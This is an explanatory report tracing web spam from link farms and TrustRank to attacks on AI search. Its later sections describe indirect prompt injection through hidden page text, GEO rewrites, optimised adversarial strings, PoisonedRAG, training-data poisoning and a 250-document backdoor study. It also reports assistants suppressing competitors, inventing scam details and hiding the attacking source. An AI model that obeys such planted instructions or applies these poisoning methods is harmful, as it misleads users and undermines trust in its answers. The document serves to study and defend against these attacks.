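A link farm is a group of pages that exist only to raise the score of a target page. Suppose the owner of page 4 creates six new pages. Each has a single link, to page 4, and page 4 links back to all six. Every new page starts with the fixed 0.15, which the formula gives to any page at all, and passes 85% of its score to page 4. Page 4 sends 85% of its own score back to the farm, and most of that returns. Together with the half of page 3's score that page 4 already received (0.30),

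$$PR(4) = 0.15 + 0.85\,(0.30 + 6 \times 0.15 + 0.85 \times PR(4))$$

which gives 4.22.

| Page | Links to it come from | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Pages 1 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | Page 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Page 3, then also the farm | 0.41 | 4.22 |
| Each farm page | Page 4 | – | 0.75 |

Page 4's score is now seven times page 3's, and even the empty farm pages score higher than page 3. If page 4 had not linked back to the farm, its score would have been only 1.17.

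*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) showed that a given set of farm pages raises the target's score the most when every farm page links only to the target and the target links only to farm pages. With $d$ at 0.85, each extra farm page adds about 0.46 to the target's score. Links from outside the farm also help, and spammers can get them by posting on unmoderated message boards. An outside link that passes on a score of 15 adds as much to the target's score as 100 farm pages.

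Spammers can also cooperate. Under the formulas of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, two spammers with 100 farm pages each and no outside links would each have a target page that scores about 46. If the two targets link to each other and drop their links back to the farms, both scores rise to 86, because the targets no longer pass score to farm pages, which don't need to rank. The researchers wrote that spammers were already using all of these structures. Search engines could not treat every such pattern as fraud, because hobbyists with a shared interest had long linked their sites in a ring, the same shape as one of the spam alliances.

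### Trust from a hand-checked list

The weak point in PageRank is the fixed 0.15 that every page receives for existing, since anyone can make more pages. Brin and Page had already written that giving this fixed part only to a chosen page or group of pages could make deliberate manipulation "nearly impossible".

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues published in 2004, is a version of this idea. A person checks a small set of sites, called seeds, and only the good ones receive the fixed part. Trust then flows along links as in PageRank:

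$$T(A) = (1-d)\,s(A) + d\left(\frac{T(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{T(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

where $s(A)$ is 1 divided by the number of good seeds if $A$ is one of them, and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because someone who makes a useful page has little reason to send readers to spam. Trust also shrinks with each step away from a seed, since a page five links away is a less certain bet than a page one link away.

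If a checker approves only page 2 of the four-page web, trust reaches page 4 through a link from page 3 and then circulates between page 4 and its farm. Page 4 ends up with 0.31, more than the approved page's 0.23. Without a farm it would have had 0.08. Without the link from page 3, page 4 and its farm would have no trust, even with a million farm pages. Sixty farm pages would do no better than six, so under TrustRank a spammer gains by getting links from trusted sites rather than by creating more pages. The example exaggerates the leak of trust because page 3 has only two links and so gives away half of its vote. Page 1 may be perfectly good, but it has no trust because no page links to it.

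Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on every site that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, about 31 million. To find seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them by following links. The top of the ranking was full of spam because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a public catalogue of websites, in some cases to make a page useful enough that honest people would link to it. The researchers kept only candidates listed in a major web directory, checked 1,250 by hand and accepted 178, each run by an identifiable organisation such as a government office, university or company.

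To measure the result, they sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, with the top 86 sites in the first group and the next 665 in the second. They drew 50 sites at random from each group and could judge 748 of the 1,000. Of those 748, 135 were spam. In the second PageRank group, almost 20% of the sites they could judge were spam. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, they found virtually no spam in the first five. Spam sites from the second PageRank group ranked seven groups lower under TrustRank, on average.

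TrustRank did much less further down the list. Of the sampled sites in the top ten groups, 86% were good, against 82% of the whole sample, and those groups held only 55% of the good sites. More than a third of all sites had no links to them, so the method could not tell them apart. Spammers could also still attract honest links by copying reference material, or post their own links on message boards. One of the three researchers made all the judgments about which sites were good, after watching professional spam checkers at work, so the results depend partly on his judgment. But the top of the list matters most to searchers, and the improvement there was large for a few weeks of checking. TrustRank did not evaluate what a page said, and *Topical TrustRank* (2006) noted that no method could detect every kind of spam at once.

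### Judging a page by its text

Ntoulas and colleagues studied the text of web pages. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, and labelled each one by hand. They found 2,364 spam pages, or 13.8%. In smaller samples by web domain, about 70% of .biz pages were spam, but none of the pages on .edu, which American universities use. These shares are probably too low for the web as a whole, since MSN's crawler already avoided some spam.

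The researchers then looked for measurable differences between spam and other pages. A compression program stores a repeated passage only once, so repetitive pages shrink a lot. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Most pages with 24 or more words in the title were also spam. Pages made of random words contain three-word sequences that almost never occur in ordinary English, and the researchers could score this without analyzing grammar.

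Each test was weak on its own. Compression was the best, but it caught only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12% of all pages. The researchers therefore combined the measurements in a decision tree, a program that classifies each page by checking it against a series of thresholds. They trained the tree on nine tenths of the sample, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every page had been tested. One tree caught 82.1% of the spam. Ten trees voting together, each with extra training on the pages the previous ones had got wrong, caught 86.2%, and 91.1% of the pages they flagged were spam.

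They also flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, a false positive rate of 1.3%. In an index of 100 million pages with the same mix, that rate would remove more than a million legitimate pages from the results. The owners might never learn why they had lost visitors, whereas someone missing an email can check the spam folder.

The test did not show how well the measurements would work once spammers responded to them, because the training and test pages came from the same month and the people who made them didn't know about the measurements. Ntoulas and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as spammers adapted. They said that adding common words to a meaningless page, as spammers had done with email, could fool one of the measurements. They thought it would be hard to fool all of them at once, but they did not try.

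### What Google changed

Google has changed its ranking many times. Five of the changes stand out because each was aimed at a tactic that had become common.

In November 2003, just before the Christmas shopping season, many commercial sites suddenly dropped in Google's results. Website owners called the change Florida. Google did not explain it in detail, but people in the SEO trade generally thought it targeted pages that repeated the exact phrases shoppers typed. Some shops that lost visitors said they had only followed common advice.

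The second change dealt with links in public comments. Anyone could comment on a blog, and spammers wrote programs that posted links on thousands of blogs. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and MSN agreed to give no ranking credit to links tagged "nofollow", and blog software soon added the tag to comments automatically. Search engines did not have to judge which of these comments were spam, because none of the tagged links earned credit. Comment spam continued anyway, because posting took almost no effort and some sites did not use the tag. Google's policies still include an example of it, a forum post that thanks others for "great info" and is signed with the words "best pizza san diego".

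By 2010, content farms were paying writers small sums for very large numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for. The articles were original, grammatical and visible, so most of them would have passed the tests that Ntoulas and colleagues had designed. Google responded in February 2011 with Panda, a classifier built to reproduce the judgments of outside testers, who had answered questions about a set of sites, such as whether they would give a site their credit card number. Google said that Panda noticeably changed the results of almost 12% of searches in the United States. Panda could lower the ranking of a whole site, so a publisher's thousands of poor articles could also hurt the ranking of its few good ones.

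Google's Penguin update of April 2012 targeted bought links and link networks. Google had long tried to ignore such links, but Penguin lowered the ranking of the sites they pointed to. Dishonest sellers could therefore harm a competitor by buying bad links and pointing them at its site. Email spammers similarly used a filter's own training to make it block honest mail. Later in 2012 Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore spam links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

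In March 2024 Google announced rules against three practices that had become more common, including mass-produced content. It already had a rule against automatically generated text, but spammers could evade it by hiring cheap writers or having people touch up a machine's output. The new rule covers low-value content spread over many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created".

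The other two concern reputations that someone else earned. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. A spammer can exploit this by renting space on a respected site, for example to put a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. Google's rule against this took effect in May 2024. A spammer can also buy a web address after its owner has let it lapse. Google's example is casino content on what was once an elementary school's site. Google reported that the March changes cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but outsiders cannot check this figure. Google now applies its policy on rented space differently in the European Economic Area, where it may rank the rented pages separately from the host site but does not penalise them by hand. Its policies now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI-written answers.

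### Product reviews, measured for a year

Two months before the March 2024 announcement, a German team published one of the few outside measurements of how well search engines were coping with spam. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, noted that the evidence for complaints about deteriorating search results had always been anecdotal. They ran 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo repeatedly over a year. They looked at how heavily the pages in the results had been optimised for search engines, how good the text was, and whether the pages used affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys.

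Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised, carried more affiliate links and showed signs of lower text quality. Only a small portion of product reviews on the web use affiliate marketing, but the majority of the search results do, according to a passage that beSpacific reprints. People who earn a commission have a reason to spend money on their ranking, and this finding suggests that the spending works.

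Search did not necessarily get worse. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* quotes the researchers' conclusion that Google's results "seem to have improved" to some extent between the start and the end of the year, although 404 Media's headline was *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Google also did better than Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to Fortune (2024). One year of data cannot show whether results were better in 2010, and the study did not cover searches for news, medical advice or train timetables. An affiliate link does not make a review dishonest, and Google's rules allow such links. Google's ranking updates had a positive but temporary effect, and the researchers thought that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game" against SEO spam. That judgement applies to product reviews, where a high ranking is very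 valuable and hardly any ordinary reader can check a review before buying.

### What a forgery costs

Links were good evidence of a page's quality in 1998 because people made them for their readers. Once search engines ranked pages by links, links were worth money, and people began to sell them and build link farms. The same thing had happened to search terms on a page a few years earlier, and it happened to original articles before Google's Panda update. Each signal became less reliable because engines relied on it, which gave people a reason to produce the signal without the quality behind it.

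Signals seem to have lasted longer when they were harder or more expensive to forge. Anyone can add words to their own page for free, and by 1997 engines that relied on those words were returning mostly junk. A farm page costs a little for hosting and perhaps a domain, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed that such costs limit the size of any farm. A university link exists only if someone there chooses to add it or is tricked into doing so. The rules of March 2024 are good evidence that this kind of reputation still affected ranking after 25 years, since nobody would rent space on a medical site to rank higher if it didn't help.

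The history does not prove that cost was the reason. Google keeps the weights of its many signals secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one mattered in a given year. Links may also have lasted because Google kept repairing them, as it did with nofollow and Penguin. Still, the pattern fits the break-even condition for email spam. Ntoulas and colleagues had made the same argument when they wrote that "victory does not require perfection", since a defence only has to catch enough spam to make cheating cost more than producing a useful page.

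Central checking makes spamming harder, since publishing a million pages brings a spammer no closer to a place among 178 hand-picked sites. But checkers are slow and can evaluate only some sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues left 43 sites out of their sample, most of them East Asian, because they could not evaluate them properly, often for lack of a translation. An approved site can also change after the check, so they chose seed sites backed by institutions. But institutions can sell access, and a respected publisher that is short of money may rent a page to a spammer for a low price.

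## First demonstrations against language-model search, 2022 to 2024

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside showed that a user could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, abandon its task. The developer had instructed the model to translate whatever the user typed, but if the user typed a new instruction, the model followed that instead. Within days another programmer, Simon Willison, named the trick prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a command typed into a web form. At this stage the attacker was also the user, so the usual result was an odd answer or a leak of the developer's instructions.

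The risk grew when chatbots began to read the web. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which searched the web before it answered. The next month Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, used invisible text on his own web page to tell Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing Chat did. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had hidden a request for the word "cow" on his page. He forgot about it until he connected GPT-4 to the web, asked about himself and saw the word in the answer. The professors gave instructions in invisible text, which web spammers had long used to add keywords to a page. However, both asked about themselves, and a person's own page is usually among the first results for their name.

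### Steering an assistant through a web page

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tested what an attacker could do with it. Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in HTML comments, notes in a page's code that browsers don't display, and opened the pages from their own computers. They also built assistants on GPT-4 with mock email, memory and web search.

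One page made Bing Chat tell the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify their account within a time limit to claim it. The page's instructions gave only the goal, and Bing Chat added the time limit. Other pages made it stop using the New York Times as a source, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, or include an undisclosed advertisement in its answers. In the mock assistants, a planted email made the assistant forward the attack to the user's contacts. Another attack wrote itself into the assistant's memory and took effect again in a later session, when the user asked about the previous conversation.

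Greshake and colleagues reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, but that instructions hidden in software code had much less effect inside larger programs. They did not measure success rates, so their demonstrations showed which attacks were possible but not how often they would work on a typical user. Later researchers measured success rates and showed that an attack could work without the user opening the attacker's page.

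### Rewriting pages to win citations

A few months later, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) studied how honest website owners could get AI search to cite them more. Their paper, *GEO*, coined the term generative engine optimization. They collected 10,000 questions, along with the text of the top five Google results for each, and kept 1,000 for the test. For each of these, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways. GPT-3.5 then answered the question from the five pages, citing its sources.

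Their main measure of a page's visibility counts the words in the sentences that cite it, and gives more weight to sentences near the top:

$$V(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/N}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite page $c$, $S$ is the set of all sentences in the answer, $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is its position and $N$ is the number of sentences. The researchers then rescaled the scores to add up to 100% across all the pages in an answer. Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words. The first cites page A, the middle two cite page B and the last cites page C. Word count alone would give pages A, B and C scores of 25%, 50% and 25%, which the weighting changes to 35%, 48% and 17%.

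| Rewrite | What the language model did to the page | Average visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 19.3% | – |
| Keyword stuffing | Added words from the question | 17.7% | −8% |
| Unique words | Added unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Authoritative | Made the tone more persuasive | 21.3% | +10% |
| Easy to understand | Simplified the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Technical terms | Added technical vocabulary | 22.7% | +18% |
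| Cite sources | Added references to sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Fluency | Made the text read more smoothly | 24.7% | +28% |
| Statistics | Replaced general statements with figures | 25.2% | +31% |
| Quotations | Added quotations from credible sources | 27.2% | +41% |

Keyword stuffing, which had fooled the search engines of the 1990s, lowered a page's visibility. The best rewrite raised a page's share of the answer from about a fifth to just over a quarter. The claim that GEO raises visibility by 40%, which GEO sellers still repeat, comes from this result. On a second measure, GPT-3.5's rating of each source's prominence, the best improvement was 28%. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1.

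In the successful rewrites, a language model added details that usually indicate careful work. In one example it added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots over a decade, with no source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Inventing a statistic is much easier than forging a link from a university.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested applying the same rewrite to all five pages. When every page added references, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, and the top page lost 30%. The researchers hoped that this would help small businesses compete with large ones, but it would help a spammer in fifth place just as much.

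A later review of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it was the best result on one measure in one set-up. The review found that general-purpose rewrites transfer poorly to other settings, and it expresses low confidence that any honest rewrite durably makes a page easier to find across several AI search engines.

### A string of nonsense on a product page

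Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, searched for text that would push a product to the top of a list, whether or not the text made sense. They wrote a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines, gave it to Llama-2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and asked for affordable machines. Their first target was the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199 and almost never appeared in the answers.

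They added a row of placeholder tokens to the ColdBrew Master's entry and improved it step by step. The aim was to minimise

$$L(x) = -\log P(\text{“1. ColdBrew Master”} \mid \text{prompt containing } x)$$

where $x$ is the added string and $P$ is the probability that the model begins its list with the target. A lower $L$ means a higher probability. At each step a program picked a token in the string and used the model's weights to estimate which replacements would lower $L$ the most. It then swapped in one of those. Within 100 steps the ColdBrew Master had moved to first place. Llama-2 called it one of two "relatively inexpensive options", although the catalogue included a $29 coffee maker.

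At first, when Kumar and Lakkaraju ran the model 200 times with the ten products in random order, the string improved the ColdBrew Master's position in only about 40% of runs. For a second target, an $89 machine that usually came second, the string lowered the machine's position about as often as it raised it. They then also shuffled the products while searching for the strings, and the resulting strings worked much more reliably for both machines.

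A seller can use this method directly only on a model whose weights are available. Kumar and Lakkaraju noted that strings found in a similar way had worked on closed models such as GPT-4, but they did not test their own strings on those models. The string also looked like random typing, so a person or a simple filter could spot it. *StealthRank* (2025) tried to find strings that read more naturally, but its example for the ColdBrew Master is still in broken English.

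### Reordering real products

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) used manufacturers' web pages for real products in 50 categories, such as tablets, with eight brands in each. A model received a category's eight pages and wrote a recommendation. The first product it mentioned scored 8 and the last scored 1.

Before attacking anything, the researchers tested what determined the models' rankings. They paired one tablet's name with another's description and shuffled the order in which the model read the pages. The results varied by model, with GPT-4 Turbo relying heavily on the product's name and hardly at all on the page's text. All the models favoured pages that came earlier in their input. The 2026 review of GEO likewise concludes that the order of the pages and their relevance often matter more than the wording.

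The researchers then tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category. They had one language model write an instruction to add to the product's page, test it, read the resulting recommendations and write improved versions. They kept the best few and repeated the process. With GPT-4 Turbo, the target's score rose by 5.0 points on average, or 83% of the possible gain. A product that rises from 2 to 7, for example, gains five of a possible six points. The attacks achieved 96% of the possible gain with Llama 3 70B, 76% with Mixtral 8x22 and 58% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though ordinary page text influenced it so little. Pfrommer and colleagues suggested that training a model to follow instructions may make it sensitive to instructions anywhere in its input.

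They also put altered pages on a web server and gave the links to Sonar Large Online, Perplexity's web-connected model. The instructions, developed against GPT-4 Turbo, raised the target's score by 2.9 points, or 54% of the possible gain. They did not need access to Sonar's weights, but they repeated each page's instruction 15 times to make sure the model would read it.

### Cameras on Bing and Perplexity

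Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked AI search services in public use. They put 50 pages for fictitious cameras, books and news stories on their laboratory's website. Some pages had instructions in white, size-one text telling the assistant to recommend only the page's product and not to mention the instruction. The researchers then asked Bing Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, to look at products on the site and recommend one.

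Without an attack, Bing always recommended both of two comparable cameras. When one camera's page carried an attack, Bing often left out the other camera, so it recommended the one with the attack 2.5 times as often. The attack also worked against brands the model already knew. When the fictitious cameras competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the fictitious ones 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one. It recommended the real ones 57.9% of the time.

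In some cases, the attack needed no instruction, and greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was enough. The researchers also tested plugins, outside services that an assistant can choose to use, by changing the descriptions the assistant reads before choosing. Ordinary praise for a news plugin had no effect, but accusing its rivals of human trafficking and money laundering worked, even without an explicit order. The strongest attacks raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%.

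An attack on one page can also promote another page. The researchers invented a newspaper, hosted it on one page, and put an instruction on a different page telling Bing to promote it and leave out all other news sources. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for attacks on the product's own page. It worked best when the attacking page came last in the model's input. In 80% of the successful cases Bing did not mention the attacking page, and the newspaper's owner could plausibly deny involvement. Dishonest sellers had previously bought bad links to make Google penalise a competitor, but that worked only if Google made a mistake. With this method, an attacker can tell the assistant directly to leave the competitor out.

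### Why every seller would attack

If one seller gains by attacking, its competitors have a reason to attack too. Nestaas and colleagues tested this by asking Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products and varying how many of the pages carried an attack. A seller did better by attacking, however many others attacked. But as more sellers attacked, the assistants recommended every product less often than when no seller did. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages carried attacks.

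This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if nobody had defected. The table shows it with illustrative figures for two sellers and 100 shoppers. Each shopper is assumed to buy one recommended product, with shoppers splitting evenly if there are two, and to buy nothing if the assistant recommends nothing.

| | Seller B stays honest | Seller B attacks |
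|---|---|---|
| **Seller A stays honest** | A sells 50, B sells 50 | A sells 20, B sells 80 |
| **Seller A attacks** | A sells 80, B sells 20 | A sells 35, B sells 35 |

The top-left cell follows from the finding that Bing always recommended both cameras when neither page attacked. The cells with one attacker assume that Bing always recommends the attacker, so the 2.5-fold difference means it recommends the honest seller to 40 of the 100 shoppers. Those 40 shoppers split evenly between the sellers and the other 60 buy from the attacker, which gives the attacker 80 sales and the honest seller 20. The bottom-right cell assumes that the assistant recommends nothing to 30 of the 100 shoppers when both sellers attack.

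A sells more by attacking, whether B attacks (35 instead of 20) or not (80 instead of 50). The same is true for B, so both attack and sell 35 each, when they could have sold 50 each if neither had attacked. Shoppers lose too, since 30 of them get no recommendation.

If the assistant ignored both hidden instructions, the sellers would go back to 50 sales each and an attack would gain nothing. The assistant could also drop any page on which it finds such an instruction. If it finds them with probability $q$, an attack against an honest competitor brings in $80(1-q)$ sales on average, which is less than 50 once $q$ is above 37.5%. At least in this example, detection could be far from perfect and still remove the incentive. Exaggerated claims that contain no instruction would be much harder to detect, and Nestaas and colleagues doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between manipulation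 and ordinary SEO.

The researchers told the affected companies about the attacks in March 2024, and Microsoft replied that it was building additional protections. According to the 2026 review, later studies with several competing optimisers also found that competition can erode the gains.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Sellers compete to be chosen by an assistant, but an attacker may want it to give a false answer to a particular question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of attack on systems that answer from a fixed collection of texts, such as a company's documents or a copy of Wikipedia. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for giving a model retrieved texts to answer from. In the paper's example, an attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook" when someone asks who runs OpenAI.

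The retrieval program turns the question and every text in the collection into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. It passes on the $k$ texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A planted text must therefore meet two conditions. It has to be close enough to the question to be among those $k$ texts, and it has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. These can conflict, since a copy of the question would be easy to find but would contain no answer. Zou and colleagues solved this by writing each text in two parts:

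$$P = S \oplus I$$

where $I$ is a passage that supports the false answer, $S$ is a passage that makes the whole text resemble the question, and $\oplus$ means joining them end to end. The attacker writes $I$ first and then adds an $S$ that doesn't weaken it.

In one test, researchers added five planted texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. They did not need access to the retrieval program or the model. The tiny proportion of planted texts matters little because the model reads only the closest matches to each question. If a system reads five texts, all five could be the attacker's.

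Zou and colleagues found that rewording the question did not stop the attack. Checking for unusual text also failed, because the planted passages were ordinary prose. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported better results than existing attacks with only one planted text per question. But these systems choose texts mainly by how closely they resemble the question, much as search engines did before PageRank. An attacker on the open web also has to overcome the signals that search engines have added since, such as links and site reputation.

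### Assuming the page would be found

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the model would read their text.

| Experiment | How the planted text reached the model | What a real attacker would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat in the Edge browser | The user had the page open | Get the user to visit the page |
| GEO rewrites | The page was already in Google's top five | Reach the top five and stay there after the rewrite |
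| Coffee machines | The product was always in the catalogue the model read | Have the shop or search engine select the product |
| Fifty product categories | The model received all eight pages, or links to them | Rank among the pages the engine reads |
| Fictitious cameras | The request named the laboratory's website | Rank for an ordinary request, such as one for a good camera |
| PoisonedRAG | The text was in the collection and had to win a similarity search | Add text to the collection |

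Researchers had an ethical reason to do this, because getting fake cameras to rank highly for ordinary searches would have misled real shoppers. Nestaas and colleagues did run one test with an ordinary search. They added a hidden note to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They asked three models on Perplexity about the laboratory, and the models repeated the claim in all 23 answers for which they had read the page. But that page already ranked near the top for the laboratory's name, as the professors' pages had for theirs.

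The assumption matters for whether such spam pays. In the break-even condition for email, $p$ is the probability that one message leads to a sale. For AI search we can split it into three factors:

$$p = r \times m \times b$$

where $r$ is the probability that the page enters the model's input, $m$ is the probability that the model then recommends the product, and $b$ is the probability that the user buys it. These experiments measured $m$ and usually set $r$ to 1. In the test against real cameras, the attack raised $m$ from 0.34 to 0.59. If the page entered the model's input in only one answer out of 100, the assistant would recommend the camera in about 0.6 answers out of 100, even with the attack. A seller who used ordinary SEO to get into ten answers out of 100, and did not attack at all, would get 3.4.

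However, getting a page into an assistant's input may be easier than getting it to the top of Google. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot about popular topics and found that in half of the searches it read at least one page ranked below tenth, which most people would never see. Copilot also tended to send the same search queries each time, so a seller could find out which queries to target.

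However, changing a page for the model can make it harder to find. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested GEO rewrites on a full search system with 171,003 web pages, where each rewritten page had to compete again for a place in the model's input. Rewriting the main text brought only marginal gains in the answers and made some pages drop out of the search results. Pfrommer and colleagues had found preliminary evidence that their added instructions barely changed a page's embedding, so short hidden instructions may harm a page's ranking less than a full rewrite. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of AI search engines in public use, suggesting that the search stage removes traditional SEO spam but that manipulation aimed at the model still works.

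Most GEO research has kept the set of competing pages fixed to isolate the effect of the wording, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) instead publishes pages for 80 fictional brands on the open web and observes how AI search engines rank them. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 also depended on assistants retrieving the attackers' text, and several achieved this by adding it to pages that assistants were already reading.

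## Polluting training data and flooding the web, 2023 to 2026

Content pollution means adding false, promotional or worthless text to sources that people and AI systems rely on. It can reach an assistant's users through the model's training data, or through retrieval, when there is so much of it on the live web that it crowds out good sources. Researchers have made the training route work in laboratories, but the published cases of public assistants repeating planted claims to users point to retrieval.

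### Changing a dataset after its makers have checked it

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get text or images into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to make sure of it.

Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses because the files themselves are too large to hand out or carry too much risk under copyright and privacy law. LAION-400M, used to train image models, lists some 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains lapse after the list is published, and anyone who buys one can change what later users download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02%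 to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, depending on the dataset. The older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed.

The other method targets Wikipedia. Model developers train on snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals. The snapshot program visited articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would copy a given article and change the text just before. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the false version would stay in the snapshot.

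Both gaps are fairly easy to narrow. A dataset's makers can publish a hash of each file so that users can detect changes, and six of the ten datasets now do so, but the check also rejects images that an honest owner has merely resized. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have seen them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

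### 250 documents

Spammers who want to plant ordinary text don't need either trick, since developers also train on general copies of the web and anyone can publish a page. Researchers had assumed that the number of pages an attacker needs is a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, so attacks would become impractical as datasets grow.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

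They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through the data. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. To detect gibberish they measured perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is as hard to guess as one of 200 equally likely options. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents it failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200.

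| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share that came from 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

At 0.1% of the data, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the training data for two backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made an already trained model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

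The planted behaviour was very narrow. Ordinary users would never type the trigger, and presumably almost nothing else in the training data contained it, so the 250 documents had little to outweigh. A seller who wants a model to call a wristband the best on the market has to outweigh everything else about wristbands in the training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could do that. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, nevertheless reported that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. The result might apply to a brand name that users do type but hardly anyone else has written about, which would be a data void inside the training data.

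Governments put a great deal of text into training data simply by publishing it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles and looks for them in the web data that developers train on. State media make up a substantial share of that data in several languages with little text online, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. The effect on a model's answers is hard to predict. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four models built on the same base and adapted for different language communities. The one adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly.

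### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to pollute AI models is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. For example, one of the network's English sites had about 955 visitors a month.

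The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by its researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more cautiously describes a "potential intent". A contractor paid by the article would also produce millions of pages that nobody reads, so the volume alone does not establish that intent.

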